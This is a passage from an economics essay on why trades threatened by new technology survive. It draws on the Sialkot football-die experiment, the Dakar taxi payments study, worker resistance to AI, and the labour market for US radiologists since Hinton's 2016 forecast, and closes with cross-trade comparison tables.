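That factory was among the largest in Sialkot. It had bought 32 of the dies and later used them for all its production. It also paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a performance bonus, whereas more than 90 percent of the city's factories paid only by the piece.

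In spring 2013 the economists asked 18 owners who had the die why they were not using it. Ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. Four blamed problems with printing logos on the new pattern, although a redesigned printing screen cost only about $6.

### Why cutters objected and owners listened

The new die saves material, which the owner pays for, but takes the cutter longer to position. A cutter who earns a fixed sum per ball therefore earns less per hour. Cutters who had practiced for about a month still took 27 percent longer per sheet than with the old die. If pentagons take up a third of cutting time, cutting a ball takes about 9 percent longer and hourly pay falls by about 8 percent. Beginners could expect a larger loss, and they did not know how much faster they would become with practice.

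The owner could easily have made up the difference. Cutters typically earned about 1.5 cents a ball. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long, raising the rate to 2 cents would have restored their hourly pay and left the owner with about three-quarters of the saving on material.

Few owners offered cutters extra pay for using the new tool. Ten of 24 factories did not change their head cutter's pay during 13 months in which prices rose by about 8 percent. Some owners told the economists that paying extra for one new tool would lead workers to expect more for the next, and others had not thought of it. Most cutters felt it was not their place to suggest a different pay scheme.

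Atkin and colleagues explain why owners trusted advice from people with a reason to mislead them, using a model in which the owner knows less about cutting tools than the cutter does. Suppose that out of ten new tools, five only slow the work, four speed it up, and one slows it but saves enough material to be worth using. A cutter paid by the piece will recommend the four fast tools and reject the other six. An owner who always follows this advice avoids five bad tools and misses one good one, which is reasonable if the owner cannot tell the good one from the bad ones.

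The previous change of die in Sialkot fits this account. In 1994 factories began to replace a die that cut one pentagon at a time with one that cut two, which made cutters faster without saving material. All 14 owners who could remember the timing had adopted the new die within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 owners recalled no resistance from cutters.

### A month's wage for a demonstration

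In September 2013 the economists again randomly divided the factories, this time the 31 that had received the die and were still in business. Owners of 16 factories got a reminder of the die's benefits and the offer of another demonstration. Owners of the other 15 got the same, plus an explanation of why their workers might be resisting. The economists also offered one cutter and one printer at each of these 15 factories bonuses of $150 and $120, about a month's pay. To earn the bonus, the cutter had to cut 272 pentagons from one sheet within three minutes while the owner watched, and the printer had to pass a similar test.

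| | Bonus offered | Reminder only |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 15 | 16 |
| Already using the die | 2 | 3 |
| Adopted it within six months | 5 | 0 |

Field notes from one factory show how the bonus worked. The owner believed the new die yielded only two to four extra pentagons a sheet. The cutter privately told the research team he could get 10 to 12 more, but repeated the lower figure when the owner asked. The owner then told him to cut a sheet on the spot. The cutter got 275 pentagons, and the factory adopted the die. At another factory, a cutter turned the bonus down because the owner would not pay him for the extra panels, and $150 was not worth "all the tensions in future."

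The bonus offer raised the share of factories using the die by 32 percentage points, after adjusting for factory size and earlier adoption. With only 31 factories, the true effect could plausibly be under 10 points or over 50, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the bonus had made no difference and the same five factories would have adopted anyway, a random draw would have put all five in the bonus group only about 2 percent of the time. Atkin and colleagues ran a fuller version of this test on all 25.9 million ways they could have divided the factories, and none gave a larger effect.

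A year later, in late 2014, the effect had shrunk slightly, to 27 points, and was only weakly significant because one more factory in the reminder group was using the die. The economists had expected some narrowing, since a useful tool should eventually spread to everyone. But two and a half years after receiving the die, only about a quarter of the factories in the reminder group had adopted it.

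The bonus is unlikely to have raised adoption merely by covering the cost of switching, without changing what workers told owners. The economists estimated that the die saved the median factory about $149 a month for each cutter. At an interest rate of 25 percent a year, the highest that any owner reported, a permanent saving of that size is worth about $8,000. An owner who thought the die had a 50 percent chance of working should still have valued it at $4,000, so only hidden costs above that amount could explain why the owner had not adopted it. The payments came to $320 per factory, including $50 for the owner's expenses, and would have changed very few decisions. In simulations with the same 50 percent chance, such a subsidy raised adoption by about 1 percentage point. The increase reached 24 points only when owners thought the die had a 1 percent chance of working, which is hard to believe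 after they had watched a demonstration.

The reminder did not explain the result either, because both groups got one. However, the bonus group also got the explanation of workers' motives, free sheets to practice on and a timed test in front of the owner, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of these extras.

### Strengths and limits of the experiment

In the industry cases, people chose where the new technology went or who was protected from it. Uber, for example, entered the largest cities first, and places with taxi caps differed from places without them in other ways. In Sialkot, a random draw decided which factories got help with the conflict between owner and workers. The two groups should otherwise have differed only by chance, so the experiment gives better evidence that this conflict slows adoption than any comparison of industries can.

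The experiment covered only 31 factories in one city, Sialkot, all making one product. Half of the city's football makers have 25 employees or fewer, and a larger company might have engineers who could check a cutter's claims. The die also saved little money. A rival that passed on the whole saving could have cut the price of a basic ball by only 2 cents, so owners who ignored the die were unlikely to lose customers. A tool that halved the cost of a ball would probably have spread faster, because factories that refused it could not have competed.

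The experiment also measured adoption by incumbents, not displacement. No entrant was trying to replace Sialkot's factories, and customers bought footballs the same way whichever die a factory used. The experiment therefore helps explain why established firms can be slow to adopt a better method, but it doesn't show whether slow firms survive.

Technologies that replace workers may meet more resistance than the die did. The die slowed cutting, so it would have slightly increased the demand for skilled cutters, who stood to lose some hourly pay but not their jobs.

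### Taxi drivers in Dakar

*Asymmetric Information and Digital Technology Adoption* (Houeix, 2026) reports a similar conflict on a larger scale, in a more recent experiment in Senegal. In Dakar, a taxi owner typically rents a car to a driver for a fixed weekly fee, and the driver keeps whatever is left. Drivers can claim a bad week and pay less, because the owner cannot see what they earn. Houeix worked with Wave, Senegal's largest mobile money company, to offer drivers a way to take fares by phone. Drivers put the costs of handling cash, such as time spent looking for change, at about 10 percent of their profits, and taking fares by phone roughly halved those costs.

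To open an account, a driver had to give Wave the owner's contact details, and half of the drivers refused. Houeix offered the service again to 433 of them, telling a randomly chosen group that owners would not be able to see the drivers' transactions. This promise nearly doubled adoption. The drivers who had refused were poorer and less educated than those who had agreed, and the promise had an especially large effect on the most disadvantaged of them.

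Owners benefited from seeing the records of drivers who did adopt. In a separate part of the study, researchers posing as passengers found these drivers on the road 38 percent more often when owners could see every payment. Owners also reported about a third fewer missed rent payments, although that estimate is less certain. The feature most useful to owners therefore also kept many drivers from using the service. Wave later hid taxi transactions from owners by default.

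Cutters in Sialkot persuaded owners who already had the die not to use it, whereas drivers in Dakar could block the service before the owners they worked for had a chance to consider it.

### Workers who use AI less when someone is watching

Office workers also have reasons to avoid or hide new tools. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026), Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the job platform Upwork in July 2025 to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "dog" or "truck." Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then switch to it. The workers knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time. They earned $10, and an evaluator's scores helped decide which 30 percent would get a second job at double the pay.

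Almog randomly assigned workers to two groups. One was told that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and the other that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told both groups that the evaluator had been instructed to look for accuracy.

| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
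| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Workers whose AI use was visible spent slightly longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Telling them that the evaluator already knew they had a good record made no difference. Workers in both groups would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation.

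A worker who expects a penalty for using AI can have good reason to ignore it. Write p for the worker's confidence in the first answer, κ for the chance that the AI is right, and λ for the expected penalty for each switch, measured in correct answers. In Almog's model, the worker gets the best score by switching only when

p < κ - λ

To learn how people judge AI use, Almog asked rehired workers to rate one another. The workers could earn more by picking accurate partners, yet they penalized three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, which puts λ at about 0.36. With κ at 0.85, the confidence a worker needs to keep their own answer falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A worker who is 60 percent sure would then keep their answer, although the AI is more likely to be right. The penalty may not be pure prejudice, because if two people are equally accurate, the one who relied less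 on AI probably has more skill without it.

The job was about half an hour of labeling pictures, so the size of the effect may not carry over to lawyers or doctors. The experiment also measured whether people used AI less, not whether they hid their use. For evidence of concealment, Almog cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use in a university survey.

Workers may also keep their knowledge from AI systems that could replace them. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, showed 1,039 American workers one of two videos about what AI can do at work. One version added that employers can train such systems on recordings of their staff. Workers who saw that version were about 6 percent less willing to share useful material from their personal messages or AI prompts with their employer. They were also 10 percent more likely to say they would accept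 a pay cut in exchange for a ban on monitoring. These are survey answers, and people may act differently when a manager asks.

Managers can have similar worries. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Managers who watched a video about AI displacing workers became much less inclined to adopt or promote AI. Their inclination fell by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move a typical manager to about the bottom third of the group. This experiment also measured what people intend to do.

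Polls of open resistance report higher numbers but are weaker evidence. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) cites a June 2026 survey by the company Software Finder, in which half of 1,005 American workers said they were actively resisting new AI tools. It also reports that the investment firm Apollo found slower wage growth in occupations exposed to AI but no change in employment. If that pattern holds, many workers have the same reason to resist as Sialkot's cutters, who expected their employers to keep the gains while their pay suffered.

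## Radiologists after the 2016 prediction

Radiologists are physicians who interpret medical images such as X-rays and CT and MRI scans. Their work looked unusually easy for AI to take over, because the images are digital and much of the job is pattern recognition. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outdo radiologists within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists, pays them more and has thousands of vacancies. About half of US radiologists use AI.

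### What Hinton said

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, would outdo radiologists within five years. He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." *Is the Singularity Near* (a page on an MRI teaching website) and The New Republic both give the five-year and ten-year periods, although some later accounts mention only five years. The forecast therefore gave deep learning until 2021, or 2026 at the latest, to outdo radiologists.

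The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates the forecast that software would read the images from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the software, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how hospitals get paid and how many scans patients would have.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

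In a June 2026 interview, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton gave two reasons why his 2016 prediction was a bad one. He had not expected cheaper reading to lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the profession on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only read scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he gives no date, so nobody can check the revised forecast. He does not know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

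### A fee for each signed reading

American radiologists, or the practices and hospitals that employ them, typically earn a fee for each scan a physician reads and signs. Medicare, the government insurance program for older people, pays separately for taking the image and interpreting it. Medicare and Medicaid, the program for poorer people, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

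A radiologist paid per scan can earn more by saving time, whereas a law firm that bills by the hour has less to bill. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans a day at $30 each and earns $1,800. If AI cuts the time per scan by a fifth, the radiologist can read 75 scans a day and earn $2,250.

A radiology practice therefore has a reason to adopt AI, but it would lose the fee if it removed the physician. The gain from AI may not last, because Medicare bases its fees partly on the time and effort a service takes and can lower them when reading gets quicker. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of studies keeps rising while the payment for them keeps falling.

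### Ten years of numbers

| Measure in the United States | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Practicing radiologists | About 34,200 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| First-year training places | 1,297 (2022) | 1,478 (2026) |
| Average pay | About $350,000 (2015) | $571,000 (2025) |
| Case load (2018 = 100) | 100 | 125 (early 2025) |

The number of radiologists grew only slightly faster than the population, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body set up by the radiologists' professional association, has a count that fits the forecast period better. Imaging Technology News reports that the number of radiologists rose 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, but the number in radiologist-only practices fell 12.8 percent. More radiologists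 now work in practices that include other kinds of doctor.

Pay and vacancies show the demand for radiologists more clearly. Pay rose between 10 and 20 percent after inflation, depending on which year's survey is the endpoint. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. That is about one posting for every five radiologists, although one vacancy can appear in several postings. Hospitals are also short of technologists to operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, some 600 fewer than is normal for a labor market of its size, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026). Jones runs workforce programs at a large hospital employer there and has an interest in more training.

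Hospitals ignored the advice to stop training radiologists. They offered 5 percent more training places in 2026 than a year earlier, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). They filled about 98 percent of these, down from virtually all in 2022 (AuntMinnie, 2026). The number of applicants has fallen 15.5 percent since 2023, according to APDR, the association of radiology program directors. Some radiologists worry that talk of AI is putting students off. If so, it has not yet reduced the number of people in training, because there were more applicants than places to begin with.

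AI does far less of the scan reading in radiology than the number of cleared devices suggests. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology by 2025. That was roughly three-quarters of all medical AI devices. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of respondents who had begun trying it in radiology reported a high degree of success.

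### What the software could not do

CheXNet, a model released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most later models check one kind of image for one finding, such as a chest CT for a broken rib. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60 percent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans Americans have.

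Many models also did worse outside the hospital that supplied their training data. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record their data differently. Among models cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because the staples leave bright streaks in the image.

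*Computer-aided diagnosis*, an older technology, shows how far test results can mislead. The software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), and experiments in the 1990s suggested that it helped radiologists find more cancers. The FDA approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid $7 extra for a mammogram read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms.

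In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the clinics that adopted computer-aided diagnosis did 20 percent more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for the tool in 2018. Payment rules had helped it spread even though it did little for patients, so such rules can speed up adoption as well as slow it down.

These limits apply to particular generations of software, and some are already easing. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that newer systems can draft a preliminary interpretation of a scan or suggest diagnoses.

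### Obstacles that better software would leave in place

An AI system that read every scan perfectly would still need FDA approval to work without a physician. The FDA classifies imaging software as either assistive, meaning a physician still reads the scan and signs the report, or autonomous. The maker of an assistive tool has to show only that the tool performs as well as one already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also prove that the tool will reject scans that are blurry, come from unusual scanners or are otherwise beyond what it can read reliably. The FDA requires this extra evidence because a hidden defect could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. A company that retrains its model has to seek approval again, so the products on the market lag behind the best models.

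Malpractice insurance is harder to change than diagnostic software. Diagnostic errors lead to roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and patients often sue radiologists. Insurers fear that a faulty program would injure many patients at once, and many policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. One insurer, Berkley, sells policies with a clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion." If a hospital let software sign its reports without coverage, it would have to pay any damages itself.

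Payment rules add to the problem. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines ten randomly chosen AI imaging products. Patients could not legally use any of them on their own. Only one had a billing code, and doctors could use it only alongside human work. One reader objected that the real threat would be a hospital sending its scans to an AI company, and that regulators may restrict the products because they do not work well enough. The objection is partly right because better software would give regulators a reason to relax the rules, but someone would still have to change them.

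Radiologists also do much besides reading. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. The rest went on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and similar duties. Write a for the share of time spent reading and s for the share of reading time that AI saves. If the other duties grow in step with the number of scans, the same number of radiologists will stay fully occupied as long as scans increase by

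1 / (1 - a × s) - 1

The table applies the formula to the 36 percent in the study and to a hypothetical radiologist who works from home and reads for 90 percent of the day.

| Reading time that AI saves | Growth in scans needed, hospital radiologist | Growth in scans needed, home-based radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 29% |
| 50% | 22% | 82% |
| 100% | 56% | 900% |

The 25 percent growth in case load since 2018 would keep hospital radiologists busy even if AI halved their reading time, but it would not be enough for people who read scans all day, as Hinton's former student did. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and rarely meet patients, so the 36 percent figure for reading time may be too low for the profession today. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* makes a more detailed, task-by-task estimate and concludes that growth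 in scans will probably more than offset the hours AI saves, but many of its assumptions come from its author's own experience.

### How faster reading led to more scans

Radiologists had already become much faster at reading images in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital systems. At Vancouver General Hospital in Canada, their productivity rose 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. At hospitals that went digital, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments.

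Doctors responded by ordering more scans. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, far more than the growth in doctor visits could explain. Whole-body CT scans, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common. When a cheaper or faster process raises demand so much that total use of the input grows, economists call it the *Jevons paradox*. The paradox is also the usual explanation for why cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers.

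The evidence for the paradox in radiology is only suggestive. A 60 percent rise in scans would more than offset a 27 percent gain in productivity, but not a 98 percent gain. Scanners also got faster in those years. More recently, the first baby boomers have passed 65, and older people have scans at least twice as often as others. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) also attributes record scan volumes partly to doctors' fear of lawsuits. Demand for radiologists would probably have grown even without any improvement in reading.

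The best evidence on AI itself comes from one hospital system, which introduced software for spotting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at different times in different places. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists. The number of scans rose 16 percent and the monthly number per radiologist nearly doubled, while patients' death rate did not change. Diagnostic speed also stayed the same, so faster reading does not explain the increase per radiologist. If the two figures cover the same scans, this task seems to have needed fewer radiologists, though the profession as a whole may still have had plenty to do.

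Limits on training help explain why extra demand raised radiologists' pay so much. When house prices rise, thousands of people become real estate agents and share the extra commissions, but a new radiologist needs medical school and then five or six years of specialist training. Since 1997, Congress has capped the number of training places Medicare funds at the 1996 level. Many hospitals have paid for more places themselves. Training places grew 33 percent between 2010 and 2022, but the number of practicing radiologists grew only 12 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

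This scarcity probably accounts for part of radiologists' pay, but the profession's main association does not act like a cartel here. It has urged Congress to fund more training places, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*.

### The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI can replace some of radiologists' reading comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. In Sweden's public screening program, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to AI-supported reading. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*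 describes. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions as they read.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, later analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back for more tests, first 80,033 women | 2.2% | 2.0% |

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the interim difference in cancers found narrowly missed statistical significance, but the later one, a 29 percent increase, was significant. Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do. If two radiologists each read the mammograms of 1,000 women, they produce 2,000 readings. If the software gives a tenth of the women the highest score, the radiologists read 100 mammograms twice and 900 once, for a total of 1,100 readings, or 45 percent fewer.

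Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Doctors also diagnosed 12 percent fewer *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. That difference could be due to chance, since the researchers designed the trial only to show that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure.

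The saving depends heavily on having a second radiologist to remove, and even in Sweden a radiologist still looked at every image. In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so the Swedish method would save no readings there. Germany uses two, but its screening program requires both to read every mammogram, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. That rule would have to change before the program could copy Sweden.

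### How radiologists use AI advice

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz (2023) tested how individual radiologists use an AI's advice. They had about 180 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past cases. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the participants. Seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, but seeing the clinical history did.

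One reason is *automation neglect*, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues found evidence of it in their estimates, as *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) notes. Write O for the odds of disease in the radiologist's own judgment. Write L for how many times more likely the AI's result is in a patient who has the disease than in one who does not. The radiologist's final odds are then

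O' = O × L^w

If the AI's evidence is new to the radiologist, the right weight w is 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30 percent chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 0.43, and the AI's result has a likelihood ratio L of 9. The radiologist should multiply the odds by 9 to get 3.86, a probability of 79 percent. With a weight of one half, the radiologist multiplies by only 3, the square root of 9, and arrives at 56 percent.

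The radiologists also erred in the opposite direction. They treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same image, so they counted some of the evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can unlearn these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to have the AI advise the radiologist. American payment rules prevent giving a case to the AI alone.

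Doctors can also trust software too much. In a 2004 trial, breast screening specialists who saw computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68 percent. Many in the first group seemed to take the lack of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

Practice may reduce automation neglect. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected 30 percent of the blood clots that the AI flagged at first, and only 12 percent by the second year. But some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, so many were probably not weighing the advice well.

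### Early or wrong

AI already works without a physician in a few narrow uses. IDx-DR checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic damage, and the FDA allows clinics to use it without a doctor reading the images. The patient must be an adult who has not already been diagnosed with such damage, and the software must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the pictures are poor. Its maker promises to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they follow the instructions. Medicare pays for these exams under a separate billing code. In the European Union, Oxipit won approval in 2022 for software that reports healthy chest X-rays by itself and leaves the rest to radiologists. Approval, liability and payment can therefore all change for a well-defined task.

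Some hospital managers want to go further. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and argues that AI is not ready to replace radiologists at any meaningful scale. Both sides have a stake in the question, since Katz would save money by employing fewer radiologists and AuntMinnie is a trade publication for the people who would lose work. The Swedish trial supports Katz on breast screening, but there is no comparable evidence for most other scans.

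Hinton's forecast about reading images was too early. Software now matches or beats radiologists at a growing number of tasks, and the remaining gaps are closing, but if he meant every kind of scan, the forecast has missed even the ten-year date. His forecast that radiologists would therefore become unnecessary was wrong for the period it covered, because the number of scans grew, payment rules required a physician, and reading images was only part of the job.

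The advice to stop training radiologists was the most harmful part of the prediction. A doctor who ignored it and began training in 2017 finished around 2022, during a shortage, and has earned high pay since. A student who starts in 2027 will finish in the early 2030s and may work until the 2060s, and today's vacancies are weak evidence of demand in those decades. The Neiman Institute expects the shortage to last until 2055 without new measures, but it bases that projection largely on population growth, aging and the rate at which radiologists leave the profession.

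## What the cases share and where they differ

Seven trades have faced forecasts that a new technology would end or transform them. The table gives one forecast for each, the friction that probably did most to protect the trade, and what has weakened it.

| Trade | Forecast | Date given | Main friction | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Hourly billing will die | None, in a series since 1993 | Principal-agent problem: clients cannot judge the work | Predictable work, and clients who ask how much time AI saves |
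| Bank branches | Half will close | 2005 | Depositors' switching costs | Phone banking and near-zero interest rates |
| New York taxis | Uber may end the medallion's run as an investment | None | Regulation: a cap on cabs | Cars that passengers book by phone, outside the cap |
| Printed newspapers | Nearly all will stop printing | 2017 or 2018 | Readers' habits, a switching cost | Aging readers, and free classified ads |
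| Real estate agents | Networks will replace the middleman | None | Cartel-like custom: agents avoid low commissions | The 2024 settlement, very little so far |
| Travel agents | Networks will replace the middleman | None | None strong enough | Airlines cut commissions and sold direct |
| Radiologists | AI will outdo them at reading scans | 2021 or 2026 | Regulation: insurers pay for a physician's reading | Approval of a few tools that work alone |

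The next table gives the outcomes on five measures, over periods that differ from trade to trade.

| Trade | Volume | Price | Revenue | Rent | Way of charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Hours up 1.9% in 2025 | Rates up 7.3% | Up 12.4% at the largest firms in early 2026 | Profit up 13% in 2025 | Same |
| Bank branches | Branches down 19%, 2014–2024 | Depositors give up slightly less interest | No figure | Margin per dollar of deposits down | Same |
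| New York taxis | Trips down 43%, 2019–2025 | One fare rise in 14 years | Probably down | Medallion price down about 90% from its peak | Same |
| Newspapers | Copies down 68%, 2005–2025 | Up | Down 64%, 2000–2022 | No figure | Readers now pay more than advertisers |
| Real estate agents | Fewer owners sell alone | Slightly lower rate on much dearer homes | Probably up | Newcomers absorb most of it | Same |
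| Travel agents | Jobs down about 40%, 2000–2014 | Airline commission cut from 10% to zero | No figure | Gone on flights | Changed for flights, same for cruises |
| Radiologists | Cases up 25% since 2018 | Fee per scan probably down | No figure | Pay up 10–20% after inflation | Same |

### Patterns in the outcomes

In these cases, ways of charging have lasted better than revenue. New York's taxis have lost more than two-fifths of their trips since 2019, but passengers still pay a regulated fare for each one. Newspapers have lost almost two-thirds of their income and still sell copies and advertising space. Only travel agents lost their way of charging, and only for flights. Customers can leave one at a time, but buyers and sellers usually have to change a way of charging together. Law firms that offer a fixed price, for example, can find clients converting it back into hours.

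The pattern comes partly from how survival is measured. A business model counts as surviving until most of the trade stops charging that way, however much revenue falls.

In the cases where an outsider took the customers, incumbents' rents fell more than the amount of service they provided. A New York medallion lost about 90 percent of its value, about twice the percentage drop in trips. Travel agents lost the entire standard airline commission but kept about 60 percent of their jobs. A small change in price has a large effect on rent. If a trade earns 10 cents of rent on each dollar of sales, a 5 percent price cut removes half the rent when costs stay the same.

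Law firms and radiologists, by contrast, have earned more. They bought the new technology themselves, as banks did with cash machines, and the home-listing websites sold advertising to agents instead of replacing them. Uber, Craigslist and the airlines' websites competed with the incumbents. Seven trades are too few to show that technology hurts incumbents only when someone else introduces it, and *Demystifying Disruption*, which used data on 36 technologies in seven markets, found evidence against that idea. It found that incumbents introduced "potentially disruptive" technologies as often as entrants did, that these technologies rarely disrupted firms, and that technologies from entrants were less likely to cause disruption.

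A friction that blocks one way into a market stops protecting incumbents when an entrant finds another. New York's cap covered cabs that pick up passengers in the street, so Uber took bookings through a phone app. Congress let rival newspapers set advertising prices together, but that did not stop classified ads from moving to a website. The payment rule that protects radiologists is harder to avoid, because even a company with perfect software needs either a physician or a patient willing to pay out of pocket.

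### How well the evidence identifies each friction

The evidence is strongest for principal-agent problems, because economists ran randomized experiments on them in Sialkot and Dakar. But those experiments measured the adoption of new technology, not the survival of the old business model. The comparisons of homes listed by the same agent are also good evidence.

Studies of regulation measure displacement, but taxi caps were not randomly assigned to cities. Radiologists have no comparison group because the payment rule applies nationwide.

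The evidence on cartels is weaker because their effects are hard to separate from those of regulation, as with taxi medallions, and custom. Informal pressure among real estate agents may have maintained the old commission rate after the 2024 settlement, or the formal rule it ended may never have mattered much.

The evidence for switching costs is the weakest. A depositor who accepts a poor interest rate may want to avoid the paperwork, prefer the local branch, or never have checked the rate, and all three produce the same low deposit beta. None of the studies of bank branches or newspapers made switching easier for some customers and then compared them with the rest. Switching costs may still matter a great deal, since the order here reflects the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

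### Survival without friction

Some incumbents survive because the old model is better for some customers. Hourly billing puts the risk of a long lawsuit on the client company, which can usually bear it more easily than its lawyers can. Some readers could easily read online but prefer paper. These customers are easy to confuse with those who would switch if switching were easier.

Demand may also grow when a task gets cheaper. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, gives the extreme case of weaving. Machines took over 98 percent of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. Each hour of work produced fifty times as much cloth, so sales must have grown more than fiftyfold if weavers worked the same hours.

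The *elasticity* of demand, written ε, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Write a for the share of the old labor that a unit still needs. If the price falls in proportion to the labor, employment changes by the factor

a × a^(-ε) = a^(1-ε)

Suppose a machine halves the labor needed per unit of output, so a is 0.5. Employment rises by 41 percent if the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent if it is 0.5. Bessen adds that work can move to another occupation. Typesetters lost jobs when publishing software let graphic designers lay out pages themselves.

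Growing demand protects radiologists better than it protects newspapers, whose articles became cheap to distribute online just as their advertisers found other places to advertise.

### Why a list of survivors misleads

Most of the seven trades are well-known examples because they survived predictions that they would disappear, so the list cannot show whether frictions protect incumbents. The table compares two hypothetical worlds, each with 100 threatened trades.

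| | Frictions protect trades | Frictions do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Trades with a strong friction | 40 | 80 |
| Survivors among them | 32 (80%) | 40 (50%) |
| Trades without one | 60 | 20 |
| Survivors among them | 24 (40%) | 10 (50%) |
| Share of all survivors with a strong friction | 57% | 80% |

Someone who studied only the survivors could find more friction in a world where friction has no effect on survival than in one where it helps. A useful sample must include trades that failed, or at least trades chosen for some reason other than their survival.

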